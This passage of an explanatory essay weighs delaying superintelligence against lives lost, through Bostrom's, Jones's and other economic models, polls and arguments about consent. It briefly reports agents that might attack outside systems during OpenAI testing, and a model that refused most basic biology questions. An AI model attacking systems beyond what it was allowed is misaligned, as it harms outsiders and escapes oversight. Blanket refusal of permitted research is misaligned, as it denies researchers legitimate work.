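Kulveit mainly objects that even people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that concern for parents offsets some of the concern for children, and that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis, which he hasn't written.

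Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compares the person-affecting view to being willing to kill others to avoid one's own death. He argues that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here. Bostrom answers that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Habryka counters that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Both can be right, because a government can care less about future people than about its present citizens and still care a good deal about whether there will be any future people.

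Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate work, defends the paper and goes further than Bostrom. He thinks we should usually act for the benefit of the billions of people who are alive or soon will be, and he objects to giving them negligible weight because of speculation about what might happen in millions of years. Defenders of this view add that birth rates are falling and that political debates are almost all about the living. They also cite a survey in which participants who were asked the plainest version of the question didn't judge extinction to be uniquely bad.

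Even a small concern for future people changes Bostrom's results. One reader reran the basic model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Every launch date in Bostrom's table moved at least four years later. Near the date that is best for people alive today, waiting longer reduces their life expectancy only slightly, so a small sacrifice allows a much longer wait.

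### If catastrophe is almost certain

Bostrom's remark that everyone dies anyway was directed at Yudkowsky and Soares. They think catastrophe is almost certain, so in their view a launch would save none of the people now dying and would only take away the years they have left.

Bostrom's basic model partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. It implies that people should never launch superintelligence if the risk of extinction is 99% and safety research makes no progress. But if research lowers that risk by 1% a year, they should launch after about 36 years, and if it lowers it by 10% a year, after 16. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically engineered people of exceptional intelligence could help to make it safe. They and Bostrom disagree mainly about how high the risk is and how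 fast research can lower it, both of which are inputs to his model.

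## Models that count economic growth and future generations

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom judges an AI launch by how it affects the length and quality of existing people's lives. Economists have modelled the same trade-off with higher incomes as the benefit, and other writers have included future generations. Higher incomes justify less risk than one might expect. Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for delay, unless delay itself makes extinction more likely.

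### Growth against extinction

Suppose an AI makes everyone richer for as long as it runs, but might kill everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how long society should run it. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and each year carries a probability *d* of extinction. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*0 to *c* = *c*0 × e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−*dT*). If *u*(*c*) is a person's well-being at consumption *c*, and death counts as zero, society should choose *T* to maximise:

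e^(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*)

One more year raises consumption by a share *g*. This adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to well-being, where *u*′(*c*) is the well-being from one extra dollar. The same year brings a probability *d* of losing *u*(*c*) altogether. Gain and loss balance when:

*u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* ÷ *d*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States today it is about 6, because official valuations put a year of life at roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The value rises as people get richer, since each year of life is better and an extra dollar matters less to them. Society should run the AI until a year of life is worth *g* ÷ *d* years of consumption.

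In Jones's main example, AI brings growth of 10% a year, five times the American average, and an extinction risk of 1% a year, a figure he admits he made up. The value of a year of life therefore has to rise from 6 to 10. How much richer people must become first depends on gamma, which here sets how fast extra consumption loses value. (Bostrom's gamma applied to extra years of life.)

With a gamma of 1, known as log utility, doubling a person's income benefits them equally whether they are rich or poor. If today's consumption is set to 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption. This value reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level, which takes 40 years if consumption grows 10% a year. At a 1% annual risk, the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

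With a gamma of 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. Consumption takes 4.5 years to grow that much, and the chance of extinction over that time is 4%. With a gamma of 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk of extinction.

In the model, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount for ever, so the "years" measure how far society pushes the technology. The answer is very sensitive to *d*. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g* ÷ *d* is 5, which is below 6, and society should never switch the AI on. The answer changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%, and nobody can estimate the danger that precisely.

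Poorer people should accept more risk. With a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would gain from running the AI at any yearly risk below 4%. This supports the complaint that rich countries' caution harms the poor, although a launch would expose rich and poor to the same risk of extinction.

### When AI also saves lives

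In Jones's second model, the danger comes only once, on the day society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the highest one-off risks of extinction worth taking:

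| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a gamma of 2, well-being is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Even without AI, ordinary growth would slowly raise it most of the way to 7. Infinite wealth is therefore worth an extinction risk of only 7%. Longer lives don't have the same diminishing returns, because a second century of life adds as much well-being as the first, apart from discounting. Jones says that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units".

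So the promise of cures is a much better reason to take risks with AI than the promise of growth, because the argument from lost lives holds for almost any gamma, while the argument from lost output requires a gamma close to 1.

The table compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, but a regulator more often has to decide whether to wait. Jones's equations also apply to that decision. Assume a gamma of 2 and a risk of 3%. If AI only raises growth to 10%, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by at least about 0.14 percentage points. If AI also halves the death rate, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.6 points, which is close to the 0.75 points in the earlier break-even calculation, where AI ended all deaths.

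*‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post on an effective altruism forum, extends Jones's model to work out how long a pause should last. In August 2025, its author reported an error in the code behind its results. The corrected code shows that pausing is best in some cases that the original code missed.

### How much to spend on safety

Society can also try to make AI safer without delaying it. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes AI's arrival as given and asks what share of output people should devote to lowering the danger. American officials value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000).

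How much to spend on safety depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. People should then devote 15.8% of output to safety every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best share of output to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. All of these results leave out future people. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the share in the main case to 29.5%.

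Jones compares this with covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

A pause also gives up output for safety. If AI would add one percentage point to growth, a one-year delay costs about 1% of income a year. This is far less than 15.8%, but the loss continues for as long as the faster growth would have lasted, rather than for ten years. The delay also has to improve safety to be worthwhile. If safety researchers can use more money but would gain little from extra time, governments should fund them and let development continue.

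### Waiting to find out

In Jones's models, people know the size of the danger and never learn more about it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), they learn about it over time. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but might turn out to have disastrous uses. After a disaster, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after discovering that students learn less with them.

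A sector should switch when:

Extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck

In their example, people initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, so the chance of a disaster in the first year is 1%. Half of the sectors that had switched to the technology would then be unable to switch back. In the least dangerous sector, the damage would cancel out everything the sector produces from then on, a loss worth 50 times a year's output. Multiplying 1% by 50% by 50 gives 25%, so even this sector should switch only if the new technology is at least 25% more productive.

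The hurdle falls with each year that passes without a disaster. After 20 such years, the estimated chance that the new technology is dangerous has dropped to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. If the two technologies start out equally productive, and the new one improves by 2.6% a year against 2% for the old, the model's formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years, and that it takes about 40 years for all of them to switch.

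If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the first sectors switch sooner, after about nine years, but the last ones wait almost 60 years. A more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, so faster progress justifies more caution in dangerous sectors. This result depends heavily on the 4% discount rate. The potential damage grows almost as fast as it is discounted, so damage in the distant future hardly shrinks when converted to today's values. In the most dangerous sector, being stuck with the technology would do net damage worth about 2,000 times a year's output, compared with about 290 times when the technology improves by 2.6% a year.

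Waiting also appears to sacrifice little output because, in the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old. If AI could already raise a sector's output by a third, then under the same formula, the safest sectors should adopt it immediately.

The model's biggest weakness as a guide to a pause is its assumption that people learn at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that people might learn more from early use. If people learn about harms only by using AI, they learn nothing by waiting, and early adoption becomes attractive wherever they can reverse it. In July 2026, OpenAI learned by running its agents that they might attack outside systems, although it was running them in a test and not across the economy.

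Where possible damage is smaller than a sector's output, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt sooner. This is probably true of a program that reads mammograms. But the 2024 journal version of the paper points out that even a small chance of large damage lengthens the best delay.

Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. One remedy in the paper is to let low-risk sectors adopt it freely and make high-risk sectors wait until a set date. This would address much of the critics' complaint about medicine. However, the model can't estimate how many people would die because regulation delayed a cure, since it measures every gain and loss in output and doesn't include cures.

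### Possible people and "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) starts with an argument that resembles the invisible graveyard. Stars are burning energy that could sustain human lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If our descendants settled it and 10 billion people lived around each star, the population would be 10^23. Every second of delay in settling it therefore loses about 100 trillion possible lives, hundreds of times the number of people ever born. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

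Someone who cares about those lives might be expected to demand the fastest possible progress. Bostrom concludes that they should put safety first. A delay loses a short stretch at the start of a very long future, whereas extinction loses the whole of it:

Longest delay worth accepting = cut in extinction risk × length of the future

Bostrom estimates that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. One percent of a billion-year future is 10 million years, and the future could be longer than that because galaxies last for billions of years.

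A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by one part in a billion. In the break-even calculation for people alive today, the same delay had to lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points, which is 7.5 million times as much. The impersonal view reverses the argument from lost lives. Counting possible people makes the loss from a year's delay vastly larger than the 62 million deaths on which the graveyard argument relies, but it increases the loss from extinction by a far larger factor, because extinction eliminates every year of the future rather than just one.

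People who take the person-affecting view reject the calculation because they think nobody loses anything by never being born, whereas a patient who dies a year before a cure does. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that speed matters much more on this view, since people alive today benefit only if the technology arrives in their lifetimes.

The impersonal argument for delay also depends on assuming that humanity will last a billion years. If humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, it can expect to last only another 1,000 years, and a one-year delay has to lower the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 1%, humanity can expect to last 100 years, and the delay has to lower the risk from AI by 1 percentage point, which is stricter than the person-affecting figure. The enormous numbers come from assuming that humanity will become almost perfectly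 safe from extinction, which some proponents of faster AI think only AI can achieve.

The calculation also assumes that the delay ends. If people need advanced AI to reach that future, a permanent ban loses nearly as much of it as extinction would. A pause that lowers the risk by one percentage point but has a 1% chance of never ending gains almost nothing. The impersonal view therefore supports long delays but opposes permanent ones.

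Jones's result seems to contradict Bostrom's. With a gamma of 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the highest risk worth taking from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change the death rate, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Longer lives would benefit every later generation, and if the birth rate stayed the same, the population would grow faster permanently.

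The 91% figure again comes from a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If people can wait, future generations still get the longer lives a little later, so giving weight to the future makes it important to have AI eventually but adds little reason to hurry. On the assumptions behind the 91% figure, people facing a 50% risk should wait a year even if waiting lowers the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

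### Dangers that continue during a delay

Proponents of faster AI can share Bostrom's concern about extinction and still argue that delay could increase that risk, as well as ordinary deaths. A nuclear war or an engineered virus might destroy humanity while it waits for safer AI, and an AI that worked as intended might have prevented this.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of risk. A "state risk" (Bostrom's term), such as an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as people are exposed to it. A "step risk" comes with a single event, such as the launch of the first superintelligence. Delaying that event gives people time to reduce the step risk but exposes them to state risks for longer. A delay therefore helps only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the extra time increases the other risks.

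McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that research lowers this by about one percentage point a year. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. On these figures, a one-year delay would cut the risk from AI by one percentage point and add 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk, so the reduction would be 10,000 times the increase.

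Dangers that people create are much larger. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 this century, or 0.03 percentage points a year. That is about a thirtieth of the yearly reduction in AI risk that McAleese assumes. It would outweigh that reduction only if safety research had nearly stopped working. McAleese also thinks war could raise the risk from AI, and a longer wait leaves more time for a war to start.

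A short calculation shows when waiting should end. Let *b* be the yearly risk of extinction from everything except AI, and let the one-off risk from launching superintelligence be *p*, falling at a continuous rate *k*. Assume that a successful launch ends all other extinction risks. If people wait *t* years, humanity survives both dangers with probability:

e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*)

Another year of waiting lowers the risk from AI by *kp* and adds a risk *b* of losing the 1 − *p* chance of success. Waiting stops helping when the two are equal, so humanity should launch when:

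*p* = *b* ÷ (*b* + *k*)

This is nearly the stopping rule in Bostrom's 2026 paper, with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes replacing the yearly risk that any one person dies. Extinction from other causes is much less likely than an ordinary death, so the rule becomes far stricter. In Bostrom's main example, the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the best time to launch for people alive today is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. For humanity as a whole, with an outside extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the best time is after about 38 years, when the risk from launching is just under 1%. If the outside risk is 1% a year, the best time is after 17 years, when the risk from launching is about 9%.

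Under the formula, it is never best to wait for ever, because a constant yearly risk would eventually kill everyone. But better vaccines, arms control or shelters could lower *b* without superintelligence, which would justify a longer wait.

It also shows why governments might launch too early. A government that fears a nuclear attack may put the yearly risk to its own survival at 1% and launch once the risk of AI causing extinction falls to 9%, when the rest of humanity would be better off waiting until it falls to 1%. Better safety techniques can then backfire. If a new technique lowered the extinction risk from 15% to 5%, the government would launch when it previously would have waited, and everyone would face a 5% risk that a longer wait could have reduced.

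Proponents argue that the answer about outside dangers works only if AI would remove those dangers. A pause on frontier AI might also make *b* smaller, since more capable models could help someone design a virus. If those models would help attackers more than defenders, the risk of an engineered pandemic is a reason to slow down.

### Faster science, more dangerous science

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates whether speeding up science still does more good than harm. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs this benefit against the danger that advances in biology will soon let more people design deadly viruses.

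If those viruses can't end civilisation, faster science remains worthwhile unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of the population each year. That is about 12 million people a year at today's population, far more than in the forecasts Clancy considers most reliable. Those forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people debated such risks. Half were specialists and half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

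When Clancy includes a collapse of civilisation, the answer depends on whether the superforecasters or the specialists are right. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity over a five-year period before 2100, and the median specialist gave about 10%. The groups disagree much more about extinction. By Clancy's estimate, the specialists' figure for the yearly risk is 140 times the superforecasters'.

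In one version of the model, faster science does more harm than good on the specialists' figures if you value the future at more than 100 years of present well-being. On the superforecasters' figures, you would have to value the future enormously more to justify slowing down. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but their record is in predicting events a few months or years ahead, which is weak evidence that they can predict extinction.

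The report deals with biology and leaves out the danger of AI escaping control. It still bears on the graveyard argument, because AI that speeds up biology would bring both the cures that proponents hope for and the viruses that Clancy fears, and a pause would postpone both. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation would probably break down within a decade, which could make it hard for governments to speed up only the cures. Clancy replies that even a few years of separation could be valuable if transformative AI is near, since that AI might provide a defence.

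Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that faster growth could make humanity safer even if it makes each year more dangerous, and he developed the idea with the economist Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They suggest that we may be living in a "time of perils", with the technology to destroy ourselves but not yet enough wealth to pay for adequate protection. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. The yearly risk first rises with wealth, then falls.

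Suppose a society needs 100 years at 2% growth to become rich enough to be safe, and faces a 0.1% risk of extinction each year until then. The total risk is about 10%. At 4% growth, it needs 50 years, and the total risk is about 5%. If faster growth raised the yearly risk to 0.15%, the total would still be only about 7%. At 0.2%, the total would be about 10% again, the same as with slower growth.

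This is the best answer to the claim that anyone who cares about future people should want to slow down. It assumes that societies buy more safety as they get richer, and Clancy cites some evidence that they do, such as the growing share of research that goes to health. But the argument is strongest for risks that recur each year. Reaching superintelligence sooner doesn't reduce the one-off danger of launching it, and if safety research needs calendar time, hurrying increases it. A country could also try to grow quickly by spreading existing AI while delaying the most dangerous systems.

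The table sets out what each approach implies for a one-year delay.

| Model | Who counts | What is traded | One-year delay | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, growth and extinction | People now and later, at a discount | Income and longer life against a one-off risk | Worthwhile if it cuts a 3% risk by 0.14 points, or 0.6 if AI halves deaths (gamma of 2) | Gamma, and whether AI lowers mortality |
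| Jones, spending on safety | People alive today | Output against a one-off risk | Worthwhile if time lowers the risk as cheaply as money does | How well safety work succeeds |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Consumers now and later, at a discount | Output against damage nobody can undo | Worthwhile early on in dangerous sectors | Whether people can learn without using AI |
| "Astronomical Waste" | Everyone who might ever live | A later start against losing the whole future | Worthwhile for a cut of one part in a billion | Whether possible people count, and for how long humanity could last |
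| Yearly and one-off extinction risk | Humanity as a whole | Safer AI against longer exposure to other dangers | Worthwhile if it cuts a 10% risk by more than 0.09 points, with an outside risk of 0.1% a year | The outside risk, and whether AI would remove it |
| McAleese | Humanity as a whole | The same | Lowers total risk by almost a point if the other dangers are natural | How fast safety research works |
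| Clancy | People now and later | Health and income against engineered pandemics | Slowing science does more harm than good on the superforecasters' figures, but may do more good than harm on the specialists' much higher ones | Whose forecasts to trust, and the value of the long-run future |
| Aschenbrenner and Trammell | People now and later | A higher yearly risk against fewer dangerous years | Slower growth prolongs the danger | Whether wealth buys safety faster than growth adds risk |

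## What people say they would accept, and who is responsible for the deaths

Bostrom and Jones use estimates of what a longer or richer life is worth to people to calculate how much risk people should take. Pollsters could ask people directly how much risk they would accept, but most poll questions mention either the dangers of AI or its benefits, without asking people to weigh one against the other.

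### Polls on the pace of AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center in which 64% said so, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought the pace too fast, 19% about right and 2% too slow, with 16% unsure. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought it too fast.

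These answers show that Americans are uneasy about AI, but not what they would give up to slow it down. Nobody told respondents that slowing AI might delay cures, and many of them may not have been thinking about extinction. In the October survey, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A truck driver from Minnesota told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Respondents may also have had different policies in mind. According to 80,000 Hours, many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone switching off ChatGPT, which is far harsher than pacing.

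Polls that ask only about benefits are no better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March how AI would affect medical research over the next ten years, and 57% expected a good effect and 16% a bad one. In July, Build American AI, an advocacy group funded mainly by people in the industry, commissioned a poll. Idaho Business Review's *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns* (2026) quotes the group's director as saying that the public is "quite optimistic" about benefits such as medical breakthroughs.

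That may be true, but it doesn't show that the public wants AI to advance faster. If the Pew and Annenberg samples both represent American adults, at least 20% of Americans must expect AI to help medical research and also think it is advancing too quickly, because 57% and 63% add up to 120%.

### Questions that mention a trade

A 2025 Harris poll comes closest to asking about the harm from delay. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of Americans thought companies should take their time with AI and avoid errors, "even if that delays breakthroughs". The other 23% wanted companies to move quickly, even if that led to mistakes. But a "breakthrough" could be a cancer drug or a better phone, and a "mistake" could be a wrong answer or a catastrophe, so people who chose caution weren't necessarily accepting that anyone would die because of it.

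Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Respondents were weighing caution against losing ground to a rival, so the result doesn't show whether they would accept delays to cures.

In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few of 2,051 adults wanted to stop AI completely, and that most preferred to slow it down. CBS attributes this partly to hopes for medical discoveries and partly to the perceived need to compete, without separating the two. People may believe in the cures and still distrust the companies promising them. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% said AI developers were trying to encourage AI's use for scientific and medical advances, and 78% said developers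 were trying to encourage its use to give themselves more power.

If people reasoned as they do in Bostrom's model, older people would want faster AI development than younger people, because they have less time to wait. Poll results are mixed. Fox found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to favour forging ahead. YouGov found the reverse, with 28% of adults under 45 calling the pace about right, compared with 18% of those 45 and over. In the Harris poll, the generations agreed. None of these pollsters told older people that faster AI might lengthen their lives, so the comparison is a poor test of the model.

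None of these questions is about what risk of extinction people would accept, but a web page called *Should we build ASI* (artificial superintelligence) has visitors vote on one. The choice is whether to accept a 90% chance of a world without disease, in which people live as long as they like, and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Visitors to the page aren't a representative sample, so their votes can't show what the public thinks. The page also leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower. On Bostrom's undiscounted figures, accepting the gamble gives 1,260 expected years of life, compared with 40 for refusing it. People who refuse might doubt the promised benefits, want to wait, or care about more than how long they live themselves, and a yes-or-no vote can't distinguish between these reasons.

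A more useful question would state the length of the delay, the deaths it would lead to, and how much it would cut the risk. For example, pollsters could ask, "Would you accept a one-year delay that led to 31 million deaths if it cut the risk of everyone dying from 5% to 4%?" That delay would prevent 83 million deaths in expectation. By varying the cut in risk, pollsters could find where people change their minds and compare that with the break-even cut of about 0.4 percentage points.

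People would need some background before answering a question like that. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a questionnaire that first described experts' fears about uncontrollable AI and then the views of experts who disagreed, and pollsters could brief people on delayed cures in the same way. Wording would still affect the answers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. This doesn't mean that people would accept the risk, since they may think extinction is unlikely or prefer not to think about their own deaths.

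### Emma Pierson and other people at risk

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has more to gain from a cancer cure than most people. In June 2026 she wrote in The Atlantic, in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, that she carries a mutation that gives women a one in four chance of breast cancer by age 40. She was 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Amodei had mentored Pierson before he co-founded Anthropic, but she found herself hoping that GPT-6 would disappoint.

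Her first reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. A chess program can generate unlimited data by playing against itself, while cancer data come from experiments and trials, which take time and face ethical limits. Second, she thinks researchers have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Her students now describe an analysis in plain English and let AI write the code.

Her third reason is that institutions aren't ready for what else powerful models can do. She points to the release of Fable 5, when Anthropic was so worried about biological weapons that it blocked most basic questions about biology. For a time, this safety measure made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors, so critics of precaution could also cite the episode.

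Pierson says she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result. She accepts that a delay could lead to deaths, including her own, but thinks the likely loss is small. That makes the choice easier than her title suggests. Someone who agreed with Amodei that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95% within a decade would be giving up much more by accepting a delay.

Andreessen's manifesto calls deaths from such delays a form of murder. Pierson could be one of the victims, and she is asking for the delay. Her agreement weakens the charge of murder in her own case, but she can't agree on behalf of other patients. She could also lower her risk with surgery, but a woman who has run out of treatments might well choose differently.

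Tristan Harris, a technology critic whose mother died of cancer in 2018, addresses the graveyard argument by name in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. He grants that if AI could cure cancer, anyone who wanted to slow it down would in effect be "letting people die". But he questions whether it could and, like Pierson, mainly disputes the size of the benefit.

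Bereaved people can also be on the side of speed, or on both sides. Amodei, for example, cites his father's death as a reason to build AI in the same essay that asks for a slower pace. The best examples of patients campaigning for speed come from medicine, and include the AIDS activists of 1988 and the Abigail Alliance. The Alliance is named after Abigail Burroughs, a student who died of head and neck cancer in 2001 at 21. She had been unable to get cetuximab, an experimental drug that her doctor thought might help. The FDA approved it for that kind of cancer in 2006.

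These campaigners wanted particular drugs that already existed, and they were willing to take the risk themselves. A patient who asks for faster frontier AI is asking everyone else to share the risk.

### Whose consent?

Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should take such a gamble without informed consent. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. The polls above can't show whether such a majority would consent, since they surveyed Americans, who are only about 4% of humanity.

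Häggström also thinks Bostrom misjudges what people want. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that they wouldn't accept even 1%. This is a guess, but it matches the way people reject much smaller gambles with their lives. Häggström adds that he cares about future generations, a preference that Bostrom's analysis leaves out. He considers it paternalistic to answer that people are confused and would choose the long life if they thought clearly, and he objects to such paternalism when it involves a high chance of killing everyone.

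Proponents of speed can reply that a delay also lacks consent, because nobody asks the dying whether they would rather take the risk of a launch. If a launch needs a majority and a delay doesn't, the healthy can impose a delay on the dying by doing nothing. A majority that waits can vote again the next year, which it couldn't do after a launch that ends in disaster, but people who die during the delay can't take part in that later vote.

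One way to treat the two sides equally is to count only deaths that go against the victim's wishes. Suppose AI would end all deaths, and the dying are as likely as anyone else to want a launch. A one-year delay then breaks even when:

Cut in extinction risk = 0.75 points × (share who want to launch ÷ share who want to wait)

If people are evenly split on whether to launch, the delay has to cut the risk by 0.75 points, as in the simple break-even calculation. If 60% want to launch, it has to cut the risk by about 1.1 points, and if only 20% do, by about 0.19. Even with a large majority for launching, there is still a case for waiting if the wait makes AI much safer. The dying are probably more likely than other people to want a launch, which would raise the required cut.

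### Killing or failing to save

Matthew Barnett thinks a government that pauses AI harms the patients who die as a result. He compares a pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. A scientist who retires early only declines to help, he argues, whereas a government that forbids the research stops others from helping. If he died of a cancer because officials had blocked the cure, he would say they had harmed him, however they described their decision.

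His critics agree with him about the surgeon but not about the pause. They say a government that forces a scientist to retire wrongs her, but the patients she might have helped had no right to her discoveries, and the disease is what kills them. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without using force, so force can't be what makes the difference. They would call the deaths a cost of the policy, as Bostrom does, rather than a harm, because "harm" suggests that regulators need a stronger excuse than people who fail to prevent a death.

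Responsibility for the deaths depends a great deal on whether the cure exists yet. Suppose first that a drug works, doctors have it ready, and an official blocks it for a year, during which 1,000 patients die. Barnett's comparison fits this case well. The official can't defend the delay by saying that the disease killed them, just as someone who blocks an ambulance can't blame the heart attack. American courts have long held people liable for deliberately preventing a rescuer from giving necessary aid.

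Now suppose that a pause causes a one-year delay to a model with a one in ten chance of finding a drug that would save 10,000 people a year. The expected toll is again 1,000 deaths. But nobody was about to treat these patients, and the model would probably have found no drug. Any drug it did find would have helped only after other people had tested, paid for and made it. Calling the pause murder is much harder to defend in this case, though a government deciding whether to pause should still count the 1,000 expected deaths.

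Many real cases fall in between, because a drug exists but officials don't know whether it works. The Abigail Alliance sued the FDA to get dying patients access to drugs that had passed only the first safety tests, and relied partly on the rule about rescuers. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected the claim by eight votes to two. The majority doubted that a rule about necessary aid could override the FDA's testing of drugs not yet shown to work. That doubt matters because a drug can kill patients, as the heart drug encainide did.

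Barnett's surgeon also endangers nobody but the patient. A closer comparison for frontier AI might be an ambulance driver who wants to reach the hospital by driving through a crowd. A police officer who stops him doesn't murder the patient, even if the patient dies, though the officer should have a good reason to think the crowd is in danger. Barnett accepts that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low, so the comparison doesn't settle the two sides' original disagreement about the size of the risk.

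The distinction between killing and failing to save can still change the break-even figure. Suppose AI would prevent half of all deaths, so that a one-year delay has to cut extinction risk by about 0.37 percentage points, and suppose that killing one person is as bad as failing to save ten. If a developer whose AI destroys humanity kills people, while a regulator who delays cures only fails to save them, a cut of 0.037 points is enough. But a government might think that it kills people by delaying AI and only fails to save them if it allows extinction. The delay would then have to cut the risk by 3.7 points, a hundred times as much as under the first view.

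The second view is hard to reconcile with how people treat regulators. Congress blames the FDA for approving a harmful drug even though a company made it, so Congress evidently sees wrongful approval as more than a failure to protect. Critics describe this blame as a bias against the patients in the invisible graveyard. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save will see part of it as justified. But a regulator is more like a lifeguard than a passer-by, because its job is to protect people. A lifeguard who stops another swimmer from attempting a rescue needs a better excuse than not having caused the drowning.
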